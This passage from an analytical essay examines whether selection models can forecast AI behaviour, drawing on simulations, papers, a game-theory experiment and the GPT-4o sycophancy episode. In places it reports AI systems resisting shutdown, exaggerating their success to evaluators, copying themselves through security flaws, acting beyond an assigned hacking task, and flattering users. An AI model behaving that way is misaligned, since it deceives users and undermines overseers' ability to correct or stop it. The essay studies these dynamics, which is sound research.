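Chassang has language models do the rewriting. In each simulation, 100 AI-run farms grow barley or hops and trade with one another to make beer. Each farm then decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. In every round, 40 farms disappear. The others replace them with copies of themselves in proportion to what they invested, so farms that give more beer to humans spread more slowly.

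Each farm follows a constitution, a list of up to ten principles in ordinary language that its trading partners can see. After each round, the language model has a 25% chance of overwriting one randomly chosen slot in each farm's constitution, using only that farm's latest results. The model also revises every farm's whole constitution, mainly to add useful information such as which seeds grow well. Chassang chose the high rates of replacement and rewriting to make the simulations cheaper.

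All the farms in a simulation start with the same constitution, and Chassang compared four:

- Altruists return at least half their beer to humans.
- Enforcers also refuse to trade with farms that don't commit to returning at least 40%.
- Norm enforcers also refuse to trade with farms that are not selective about their own partners.
- Pragmatic norm enforcers share less with partners who don't commit to sharing, and relax their trading rules when the average share going to humans falls below 40%.

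Chassang first analysed simplified versions with replicator dynamics. Altruists are not evolutionarily stable, because selfish farms trade with them and expand faster. Enforcers are not stable either, because a farm can stop checking its partners without any loss, and selfish farms can spread once enough farms have stopped. Norm enforcers are stable because they refuse to trade with any rare newcomer that weakens the rules.

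Norm enforcers do worse when Chassang models a finite population with rare mutations. If they give a share s of their beer to humans, they expand faster than selfish farms only while selfish farms make up less than (1 − s)/(2 − s) of the population, which is one third when s is one half. Selfish farms then win from two thirds of the starting mixes, so the Markov chain spends almost all its time in the selfish state. Pragmatic norm enforcers avoid this disadvantage by sharing and refusing trade only when they are common. Chassang proves that, with symmetric mutation and suitable thresholds for sharing and refusing, the chain spends at least half its time with everyone pragmatic.

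The simulations lasted 100 rounds, and the table gives averages over ten runs:

| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Beer given to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

The order of the shares is broadly what the theory predicts, and it was the same when Chassang used a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Norm enforcers gave humans a larger share than enforcers did but hardly more beer, because norm enforcers' refusals to trade reduced production. Generosity declined over time under all four constitutions.

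Chassang suggests that the rare-mutation analysis helps explain why the norm enforcers failed, but this is doubtful because the takeover it describes would take far too long. In that analysis, a single selfish newcomer takes over from norm enforcers with probability (2 − s)^(−(N−1)). With 100 farms and s at one half, that is about one in 270 quadrillion. The simulated populations lost most of their generosity within 100 rounds, so frequent rewriting is a much more likely cause.

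A rough calculation supports this. With a 25% chance of overwriting one of ten slots, any particular principle has a 2.5% chance of disappearing in each round. If farms gave away half their beer until they lost the sharing principle and nothing afterwards, then without selection or the general revisions, humans would receive about 18% of the beer over 100 rounds and about 5% in the last 20. Chassang reports about 6% for rounds 80 to 100 under the first three constitutions, so rewriting alone could explain where those populations ended up.

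Altruists gave less over the whole run than this calculation predicts, which fits selection against generosity. The other three gave more, which could mean that enforcement works. But their constitutions also mention returning beer to humans in more than one principle, so a farm that lost one of those principles might still have followed another. A control that replaced farms at random, like the one in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, would distinguish between these explanations.

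Chassang calls the assumption of symmetric mutation "likely optimistic", since there are many ways to weaken or forget a principle and few ways to rediscover it exactly. The language model's training text could partly offset this, because it includes discussions of charity and business ethics that may lead the model to reintroduce sharing. The strength of each tendency depends on the model that does the rewriting. A forecaster could measure both by having the model repeatedly revise generous and selfish constitutions without selection, then counting how many change in each direction.

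The calculation also suggests that developers could use a simpler safeguard than enforcement by stopping the language model from overwriting the sharing principle. This would remove the main source of decline, but selection against generous farms would remain. Enforcement would therefore still matter, and it works in Chassang's model only because farms can read and trust one another's constitutions.

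### How general are the laws of strategic evolution?

*The Theory of Strategic Evolution* (Vallier, 2025) makes much broader claims. It concerns "strategic replicators", lines of AI systems that choose how many copies of themselves to run and receive more resources when they perform well. Vallier derives seven laws about them, including conditions for stability and a theorem on the impossibility of alignment. A computer has fully checked two of the laws and has checked the other five assuming standard mathematical results. The proofs show what follows from the theory's assumptions, but we still need to find out which AI systems satisfy those assumptions.

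Vallier assumes that innovation is rare, so the main results don't answer the objection to the small-mutation limit. Vallier also describes an extension that adds innovation under further conditions.

Vallier's first law, under which average fitness never falls and selection eliminates inferior types, also assumes a limit on how much the spread of one type harms the others. The change in average fitness is the sum of the variance of fitness, which is never negative, and an external effect, which captures how payoffs change as the mix of types changes. The law assumes that any harm from the external effect is at most γ times the variance, with γ below 1.

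The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 fails this test. Let x be the share of cooperators. Defectors earn 1 + x more than cooperators, and the replicator equation gives

required γ = (4 − x) / (1 + x)

which is 1.5 when nearly everyone cooperates and 4 when nearly everyone defects. Average fitness accordingly falls from 3 to 1 as defection spreads. The first law thus excludes the social dilemmas in which people worry most about what selection will do. It fits better where AI systems mostly do separate work and one system's success does little damage to the rest.

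Vallier also argues that "personality engineering" fails under selection pressure. This holds for a personality trait that lowers an AI system's return on computing power, if nothing compensates for the loss. A trait that has no effect on that return faces no selection, and one that customers will pay for can spread. Predicting that candour or kindness will disappear therefore requires evidence about how these traits affect returns.

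The alignment impossibility theorem concerns systems that can change their goals, the rules of selection and how they replicate without restriction. Vallier proves that these systems can escape every stable state, and concludes that stable alignment requires limits on self-modification. The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, since a system that can change everything can also change whatever kept it aligned. By the same proof, unrestricted systems could also leave harmful states.

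The theorem also covers only whether escape is possible, not how long it takes. In Chassang's rare-mutation model, selfish farms can always replace norm enforcers, but on average this happens only after 270 quadrillion newcomers have arrived. For a forecast, whether escape takes that long or 20 months matters more than the fact that it is possible in both cases.

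## Is selection on AI systems Darwinian enough for the method to apply?

AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions well enough for some kind of selection to act on them. Since 2023, AI researchers, philosophers and biologists have debated whether this selection is more like the natural selection that made many animals selfish or the breeding that made dogs obedient. They mostly want to know whether evolution could make AI dangerous, but the kind of selection also matters for forecasting, because it determines whose preferences the payoffs should represent.

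### Hendrycks's case for selfish AI

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will favour AI systems that spread at people's expense. In a set of slides, Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to ML Safety*, reduced the argument to three steps: natural selection produces selfish behaviour, it may become a dominant force in AI development, and future AI agents will therefore have selfish tendencies. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

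1. There will be many AI systems, they will differ, and new ones will resemble earlier ones.
2. Some will spread faster than others, because companies and armies will adopt whichever systems help them beat their rivals.
3. Competition will also weaken safety measures and oversight, so people's intentions will have less influence on which systems spread.
4. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour, which helps its bearer spread, often at the expense of others.
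5. The mechanisms that make some animals cooperate will not make AI systems cooperate with people.

Hendrycks supports the last premise by going through the mechanisms that lead animals to help one another. Animals help relatives that share their genes, but AI systems will resemble one another far more than they resemble people. Animals also return favours, but people will have little to offer once AI systems are better at everything. For the same reason, groups made up only of AI systems may outcompete groups that include people.

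*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with two colleagues, calls any trait selfish if it expands AI's influence at people's expense, whether or not the system has bad intentions. An AI system that helps researchers build more intelligent but less interpretable successors counts as selfish, even if it only does what they asked. Because this definition covers both helpful research and sabotage, it makes the conclusion easier to support but less useful as a forecast.

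The argument also depends on what competition rewards. Hendrycks expects an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" to outperform one that never breaks it, because the first has more options. Suppose those options earn its owner an extra 10 units a month but carry a risk of a 500-unit fine. A buyer who cares only about profit will choose that agent if the monthly chance of a fine is below 2%, and the law-abiding one if it is higher.

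### Why breeding may be the better comparison

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces", which places evolving populations along several dimensions, from textbook cases of natural selection to marginal ones. AI development differs from the textbook cases in at least three ways, which have different consequences for a selection model:

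| | Textbook natural selection | AI development | Consequence for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New variants | Mostly small and random | Often large and deliberate | The list of types can change suddenly |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Also from rivals and unrelated systems | Small, because imitation rules already allow it |
| Selection | Nobody chooses | Developers, buyers and regulators choose | Payoffs must reflect what these people want |

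Another of Godfrey-Smith's dimensions is how much an individual's success depends on its own features. This could be a greater problem for forecasters. If a phone company makes a mediocre assistant the default on all its phones, the assistant will spread however it behaves, so payoffs based on its behaviour will predict little.

Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference between AI development and natural selection is how survivors are chosen, and they compare AI development to domestication. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard AI is domesticated, since people decide which systems to develop, release and discard. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models in the wild.

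Their main objection is that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through. He uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that natural selection will act on AI, then predicts selfishness because that is what natural selection usually produces in the wild. But the broad definition includes dog breeding, which has often produced meek and obedient animals because breeders killed the aggressive ones or kept them from reproducing.

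Breeding by developers can reverse a forecast. Suppose an agent that resists being switched off finishes more jobs and, without intervention, would leave 1.1 copies for every one a compliant agent leaves. If developers detect and withdraw 20% of the resistant agents before anyone copies them, that figure falls to 0.88 and compliance spreads. The break-even detection rate is 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%. The replicator equation applies in both cases, but with different payoffs.

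*The Selfish Machine?* doesn't equate "domesticated" with "safe", because the result of breeding depends on what the breeder wants. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

Hendrycks could reply that competition will force people to reward dangerous traits. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power, which are also risky, became safer despite competition. Passengers avoid airlines that crash, and security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Regulation and liability also helped.

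These examples show that competition doesn't have to erode safety, but they may not apply to all AI behaviour. A plane crash is easy to notice and trace to an airline, whereas the users in Cheng and colleagues' experiments probably didn't notice how flattery was affecting them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees that AI won't evolve a desire to dominate, because people select it for being useful. It expects submissive, flattering systems instead and warns that they can reinforce delusions and suicidal thinking, which means breeding can do harm by giving users what they like.

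Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI differs from aviation and nuclear power in two ways. AI has so many uses that regulators will struggle to anticipate every kind of failure, and engineers can't fully explain how a neural network produces its results. But animal and plant breeders worked for millennia without understanding genes. Although they sometimes got bad results, such as poisonous potatoes, they were still choosing which plants to grow.

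An AI system that understands how people select might also pretend to be obedient. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system must already be selfish, so its pretence can't explain how selection made it selfish. To count as Darwinian, deception would have to build up over many generations without developers reacting, and they had seen no compelling reason to expect this. Harris has since given one possible reason by proving that selection can maximise deception if deception adds to fitness independently of capability. This doesn't require a selfish motive, because a system that habitually exaggerates its success will leave more copies if evaluators believe it.

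### Can breeders see what they are selecting?

In *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They report that in ecosystem scenarios, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. One such system is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

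Müller and colleagues think that AI development is moving towards an ecosystem scenario. Boudry disagreed in a PNAS commentary and its longer version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* One case they dispute is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version. Müller and colleagues consider this close to open-ended evolution. Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring, so the process is still breeding.

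A second dispute concerns how many breeders select among AI systems. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and Müller and colleagues note that later users may reward traits that the developer tried to remove. Suppose 10% of an agent's variants bait users into longer conversations. If developers reject half of those variants and none of the others, the share falls to 5.3%. If social media platforms then copy the baiting variants three times as often as the others, the share rises to 14.3%.

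Boudry replies that crops and dogs also had thousands of independent breeders, whose varied preferences produced many different breeds. Having many independent selectors makes it less likely that all AI systems will evolve in the same direction, but only if those selectors want different things. Platforms that all earn money from attention may independently favour the same behaviour.

Müller and colleagues also argue that domestic animals stayed controllable because people bred them for traits such as fur colour or milk, whereas people select AI for cognitive ability, which could close the cognitive gap that keeps humans in control. Boudry's counterexample is the chess computer, which has far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face while working on a hacking challenge are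 a more relevant comparison, since they could act on systems outside their assigned task.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that even under full human control, breeders can judge complex AI only by its outward behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a dangerous behaviour occurs once in a million tasks, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has only a 1% chance of seeing it. After release, it would occur about 100 times in 100 million tasks. In the earlier example of agents that resist being switched off, a 1% detection rate is well below the 9% needed to stop them from spreading.

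Boudry concedes in *What Does AI Want?* that developers will probably have to judge AI by its behaviour, which is risky, but notes that nearly all breeders in history did the same. This defends the comparison with domestication, but the danger remains because a developer can distribute a mistake to millions of users, while a dog breeder's mistake usually affects one litter.

In the same essay, Boudry argues that deployed language models don't deceive in the biological sense, because their propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. This is true of a single false answer that nobody acts on, but less convincing for an assistant that keeps its customers by overstating what it has done, like the approval-seeking agent in Lewis-Sandy's model. If the developer trains the next version on answers that satisfied customers, successful exaggeration will affect what that version inherits.

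The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting security flaws. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution didn't cause this copying, but think the copying makes an ecosystem scenario possible. For such systems to evolve, the copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences and survive at different rates for many generations.

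If that happened, attempts to remove them could select for those hardest to remove, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this but expects a lasting arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, though they disagree about how close the danger is. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete".

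### How could regulators tell breeding from an ecosystem?

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They propose assessing five properties of an AI system and the software around it:

- Whether it can copy itself or start new instances.
- Whether prompts, memories, tools or other components persist from one version to the next.
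- Whether it can produce variants, for example by rewriting or fine-tuning itself.
- What determines which variants survive, such as test scores, engagement or profit.
- What it can reach, such as web browsers, cloud computing or robots.

Rana and Singh also suggest limits, such as forbidding AI systems to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. These are mostly prohibitions, so they don't establish how much heredity or variation would be too much. A regulator could enforce them now, but would need further research to set numerical thresholds.

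One of their proposals is for developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of changes to prompts, memories, tools and model components. If the records also covered how widely each version spread, they would show which versions left successors and how closely those successors resembled them. Forecasters could then estimate fitness and mutation rates that they currently have to assume.

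### What happens when a developer overrules the market?

In a breeding scenario, the payoff table has to describe what both developers and buyers reward. Developers can reject a model before buyers see it, and a forecast based only on buyers' choices would miss those rejections.

Boudry argues that AI companies already select against deception, because they retrain models that appear to deceive. But Boudry gives no figures for how often companies fail to notice deception, or notice it and release the model anyway.

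A developer may also delay or restrict a model instead of rejecting it. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was expanding safety tests of its upcoming model Astra because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. About four weeks later, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had released the model. OpenAI had classified it as reaching the critical level and planned to limit its most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers rather than remove them.

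A delay of this length may have little effect on what spreads. If a model normally has 26 weeks on the market before its successor arrives, a four-week delay leaves 22. A risky model that earns 25% more per week than a safer rival would still earn more in total.

Rivals can further weaken the effect of a developer's veto, which removes only that company's model. The behaviour can still spread if another company sells a model that shares it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its work days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures meant it didn't need to slow down.

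The payoffs can therefore include Hendrycks's claim that competition weakens oversight. In the example of agents that resist being switched off, developers stopped the spread by withdrawing 20% of the resistant agents. If fear of losing customers lowered that rate to 5%, resistant agents would leave 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045 copies for every copy of a compliant agent, and would spread. Hendrycks and Boudry in effect disagree about whether the rate will stay above about 9%, the level needed to stop the spread. Researchers could investigate this by recording how often companies withdraw models that fail safety tests.

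An average rate is most informative when many developers make independent decisions. With only a few large companies, one decision can affect every copy of a widely used model. A forecaster would then do better to estimate the probabilities of release and withdrawal separately.

### Danger and predictability are separate questions

The debate combines two questions: whether evolution will make AI dangerous, and whether selection models can predict how AI will behave. Domestication is relevant to the danger, but it doesn't make selection models useless. Animal breeders have long used a simple one, the breeder's equation:

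change in the average = h² × S

Here S is how far the chosen parents differ from the population average, and h² is the fraction of that difference that their offspring inherit. Suppose a company's prompts produce candid answers 50% of the time on average. The company keeps a group that averages 60%, so S is 10 percentage points, and has a language model rewrite those prompts. If h² is 0.4, the new prompts will average 54%. This forecast doesn't require the prompts to copy themselves or escape anyone's control.

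Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market illustrates the same point. A program did all the copying, yet selection still made the agents terse and inaccurate when text was expensive. The researchers say these agents resemble the selfish systems Hendrycks described, although none of them pursued its own interests.

Harm can therefore evolve without selfish motives. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao also reject selfishness as the source of the danger in their 2026 *Philosophy of Science* paper, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. A forecaster who lists only "selfish" and "cooperative" types could miss the behaviour that does the most damage. In the token market, for example, the useful distinction was between long and short answers.

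In an ecosystem scenario, AI could become both more dangerous and harder to predict, because nobody would set the payoffs or know all the types. Even then, selection need not favour pure selfishness. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models populations of people and AI systems in which how well the AI systems reproduce depends partly on what people give back. In this model, selection can favour a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour as a hedge against risks that affect a whole population at once.

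An invented example shows how hedging works. Suppose that in odd years each aligned system leaves two copies and each self-directed one leaves half a copy on average, and in even years the numbers swap. A purely aligned line doubles and then halves, so it doesn't grow in the long run, and neither does a purely self-directed line. A line split evenly between the two behaviours every year leaves 1.25 copies per member each year, so it grows by 56% every two years. This result weakens Hendrycks's premise that natural selection favours selfishness, but only under suitable conditions, because under others selection in the paper's model favours no alignment at all.

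AI systems could also direct their own evolution, rather than being bred by people or shaped by blind selection. Boudry and Friederich expect self-improving systems to choose their own successors. A forecaster would then need to know what those systems reward, as well as what people reward. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares self-directed evolution with natural selection and with Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit improvements that their parents learned. Natural selection can be extremely slow when the best-adapted line starts out rare. If learning is effective enough, Lamarckian evolution is faster and self-directed evolution is faster still. A model that includes only natural selection could therefore predict the right behaviour but greatly overestimate how long it will take to spread.

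## Have the forecasts been checked against what AI systems do?

Researchers have compared an evolutionary forecast with how language models played a laboratory game, and the predicted and observed behaviour moved in opposite directions as the stakes rose. This doesn't refute the method, because nobody copied the models according to their success. The evolutionary studies discussed so far are theory, simulations and experiments, and none of them made a dated forecast about deployed assistants and later scored it.

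### What happened when the stakes rose

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five language models play copies of themselves in 10,000 games of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. They stated the payoffs as penalties, with 2 for each player if both cooperated, 6 for each if both defected, and 10 for the cooperator and 0 for the defector if only one defected. They multiplied all four numbers by factors from 0.01 to 1,000.

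The better move is the same at every scale, but larger payoffs act like a higher β under the Fermi rule. The researchers calculated the consequences with a small-mutation Markov chain for 100 individuals, with β at 0.1 and a 5% chance of a mistaken move. The population could use four rules:

- Always cooperate.
- Always defect.
- Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.
- Win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move that worked and changes one that didn't.

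They also sorted the language models' play by the rule it most resembled, so the two sets of results use the same categories.

| Payoffs multiplied by | Always defect, predicted by the chain | Always defect, language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26.7% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 38.2% | 39.5% |
| 0.25 | 44.6% | 26.6% |
| 1 | 60.6% | 27.7% |
| 10 | 96.9% | 27.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 28.3% |

In the chain, the four rules are about equally common under weak selection, but defectors take over when selection is strong. The share of defectors rose in all 80 combinations of population size, selection strength and error rate tested. The language models defected less as the stakes rose, and nearly all of the change came at the low end. The two columns almost match at a factor of 0.1, but only because the curves cross there, so a test at that factor alone would have made the forecast look successful.

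Han and colleagues point to two similarities between the chain's results and the experiment's. Both show the most variety at the smallest payoffs, and in both, higher stakes mainly shift play between always defecting and the two conditional rules. Neither similarity is strong evidence. Variety in the chain means that one population uses all four rules, but in the experiment it means that the five models differ from one another. The second similarity is weak because about half of the experiment's decline in defection went to unconditional cooperation.

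The averages also hide large differences between models. The share of play that resembled "always defect" fell from 66.5% to 8.8% for Grok 4.20 and from 46.0% to 17.5% for GPT-5.4 Nano, but it rose slightly for the Claude, Gemini and Qwen models.

### Why one model's play is not a population's long-run state

Even a perfect record of how these models play would not test the chain's forecast, which also depends on how users switch between models. If half of all users had an assistant that always cooperates and the other half had one that always defects, a survey of the assistants' behaviour would show 50% cooperation. If users then copied whoever earned more, the defecting assistant would replace the other and cooperation would fall to zero, although neither assistant had changed how it played.

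In the experiment, the researchers fixed each model's share of the games at one fifth, so no result could change it. The experiments with language models in the roles of developers and regulators have the same limitation. A real test would let users replace one model with another after comparing results. The payoffs needed for such a test are missing here because different models never played each other.

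The experiment is more useful for showing how payoff measurements can mislead. Grok cooperated in 27% of its moves when the researchers multiplied the penalties by 0.01 and in 91% when they multiplied them by 2, so a payoff table based on one version would badly misdescribe the other. At every penalty scale, Qwen and Grok also cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. Forecasters should therefore measure payoffs with the same numbers, instructions and language that the deployed agents will receive.

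### Could a selection model have predicted what happened to GPT-4o?

The best-documented real case is an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, that made the model noticeably more flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

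An invented example shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose the main signal scores flattering replies 0.2 lower than candid ones, while users' ratings score them 0.3 higher. If ratings have a weight of w in the total reward, flattery's advantage is

0.3w − 0.2(1 − w) = 0.5w − 0.2

which is positive when w is above 40%. A change that raises w from 30% to 38% leaves candour ahead. A second change of the same size raises it to 46%, and flattery starts to spread. Someone who knew the scores and weights could have forecast the direction, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process.

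Before the launch, a small trial suggested that users liked the update, but some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the trial and released the update. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that users had returned more often to this version than to the alternatives. After a public backlash, OpenAI began a full rollback on 28 April to an earlier version that, according to The Decoder, had its own problems with flattery.

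The next reversal came in August, after OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the older models from consumer accounts without a transition period (Willison, 2025). Users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers (Ticong, 2025). Chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". In January 2026, the company announced that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026), and it retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

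No single selection model predicts all these events:

| Event | What would have predicted it | What would have pointed the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Training increases flattery | The new mix of rewards | OpenAI's guidelines, which discouraged sycophancy |
| OpenAI launches the update | Users' return rates | The expert testers' doubts |
| OpenAI withdraws it | OpenAI's guidelines | Users' return rates |
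| OpenAI restores GPT-4o | Revenue from loyal subscribers | OpenAI's plan to replace its older models |
| OpenAI retires GPT-4o | Low overall usage | Loyal subscribers' protests |

This table is weak evidence for the method because we chose each explanation after learning the outcome. Because the method allows several selection routes, an analyst can attribute any rise in flattery to users and any fall to the developer. A forecaster in early April 2025 would have had to predict whether the influence of users or the developer would prevail, and when.

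Models of gradual spread would also have predicted a slower change. The flattering update reached ChatGPT's users within two days, and the rollback took about one. Its share of users rose from zero to nearly 100% and fell back to zero in less than a week, without any user copying another.

The choice of type matters here too. GPT-4o disappeared from ChatGPT, but some of its style survived. OpenAI said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. According to The Decoder, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 because of competition, and the company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A forecast that GPT-4o would vanish and a forecast that its warmth would persist could both have been right.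 Neither would have covered flattery, since a warm assistant can still disagree with its user.

If people protest whenever a familiar model disappears, the protests may reflect the difficulty of switching more than a taste for flattery. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in February that users were protesting partly because the newer model seemed cold. In October, 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, described supporters who were still campaigning for GPT-4o and wanted OpenAI to publish its weights. But users also objected when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November. Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that fans of the model considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior.

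In May 2025, experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was an industry-wide problem with no easy fix. That expectation has held up so far, as Conlon and Schwardmann found a flat trend. But the experts based their view on how companies train models, not on an evolutionary calculation, and a forecast of "no change" would have done equally well. A forecast based on OpenAI's intentions would have predicted less flattery. It is harder to tell from anecdotes whether ChatGPT in particular has improved. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users find it as flattering as ever, while the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise.

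### Why do leading models differ so much in how often they guess?

All the models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested flatter users, but models differ widely in how often they guess. In autumn 2026, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often models give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Of the questions that each model failed to answer correctly, Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon on 11%, compared with 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

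If either guessing or saying "I don't know" served every customer better, and customers responded strongly, selection should eventually remove the other. Both may persist because they suit different customers. Suppose a guess is right 20% of the time, a right answer gains 1 unit and a wrong one loses c units. Guessing is better than saying "I don't know" if 0.2 is greater than 0.8c, which means c is below 0.25. Someone looking for story ideas might accept those odds, but a lawyer checking a precedent would not. If customers' different needs explain why both behaviours persist, cautious models should be most popular where mistakes do the most harm, and should lose those customers if they start guessing.

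Niches can also exist within one product. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default personality couldn't suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. If companies let users choose how readily an assistant guesses, both behaviours could last indefinitely without any company specialising.

Another possibility is that selection on guessing is weak. People may choose an assistant because it is cheap, fast or already on their phone, and they may not notice a wrong answer. The differences would then mostly reflect how each company trains its models. Both low rates come from Google models, which fits this explanation, although two models are too few to establish a pattern. An experiment could test it by changing only how often an assistant guesses, which should barely affect usage if selection is weak.

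There may also have been too little time for a shift to show. Suppose cautious models start with half the market and their use grows 2% a month relative to that of guessing models. Their share would be only 53% after six months. It would reach 77% after five years, but only if each new release behaved like the one it replaced. A company that retrained its cautious model to guess would undo years of those gains at once.

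Artificial Analysis's figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. They describe models at roughly one moment and not all at the same effort setting, and they don't include how many people use each model. Repeating the test over several releases and weighting the results by usage would show whether the rates are converging.

### What could usage and switching data measure?

Companies already collect some of the data that forecasters need. OpenAI says it records ratings, preferences between two answers and patterns of use in its trials. Published totals are less informative. The 0.1% figure for GPT-4o, for instance, depends on access as well as preference, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers. If 5% of users had access, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access.

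Records of switching would be more useful. Under the Fermi rule, the number of users who move from assistant A to assistant B, divided by the number who move back, is

e^(β × B's payoff advantage)

whatever the two market shares are. If 300 people move to B in a month and 100 return to A, β times the payoff advantage is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. The forecaster therefore doesn't have to measure β and payoffs separately, which avoids one of the main difficulties with these models. The formula fails, though, if many people switch for reasons other than comparing results, such as a new default on their phone.

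Switching data also can't show which feature made B more attractive. A company could find out by giving randomly chosen users a version that differs only in, say, how much it flatters them. The trial would have to run long enough for people to discover the drawbacks. Users in OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update liked it, but a backlash followed its general release.

A small trial can also mislead when payoffs depend on what other people use. If a company in the earlier market of trading assistants gave candid assistants to 1% of users, those assistants would earn about 0.03 each, while flatterers would earn 2. The company would conclude that candour fails, although candid assistants would earn 3 if everyone had them. To measure that higher payoff, it would have to give candid assistants to whole groups that mostly deal with one another, such as all the firms in one industry.

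### What can simulated AI marketplaces add?

*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which ten users choose among competing language models. At each step, five of them ask a factual question. Each usually picks a model they prefer, occasionally tries another, and then adjusts their preferences according to whether the answer was correct.

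The researchers first scored seven models on 500 questions. They then ran the market for 100 steps with six of the models, added the seventh, and ran it for another 100. The added model was Qwen3, the most accurate, in one run and DeepSeek V3.2, which was about average, in the other. The table compares market shares after the late entry with the shares the models would have if traffic were proportional to their test scores.

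| Model | Share implied by test score | Share when Qwen3 enters late | Share when DeepSeek enters late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 28.9% | 36.0% | 57.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.4% | 29.4% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| The other four together | 37.5% | 23.0% | 14.4% |

The test scores correctly identified Qwen3 as the leader in both runs, but they were a poor guide to its market share, which was much larger when it was available from the start. Kimi K2.5 held nearly twice as much of the market when its strongest rival arrived late, while DeepSeek did about equally well in both runs. With only ten users, chance could account for part of these differences, but the simulation shows how a forecaster could study the order of releases, which a payoff table leaves out.

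Retention may be a better measure of loyalty than market share. Kim and colleagues define it as the proportion of a user's next few choices, after first trying a model, that go to the same model. A model can have high retention with a small market share, and GPT-4o's devoted following would show up in the data this way.

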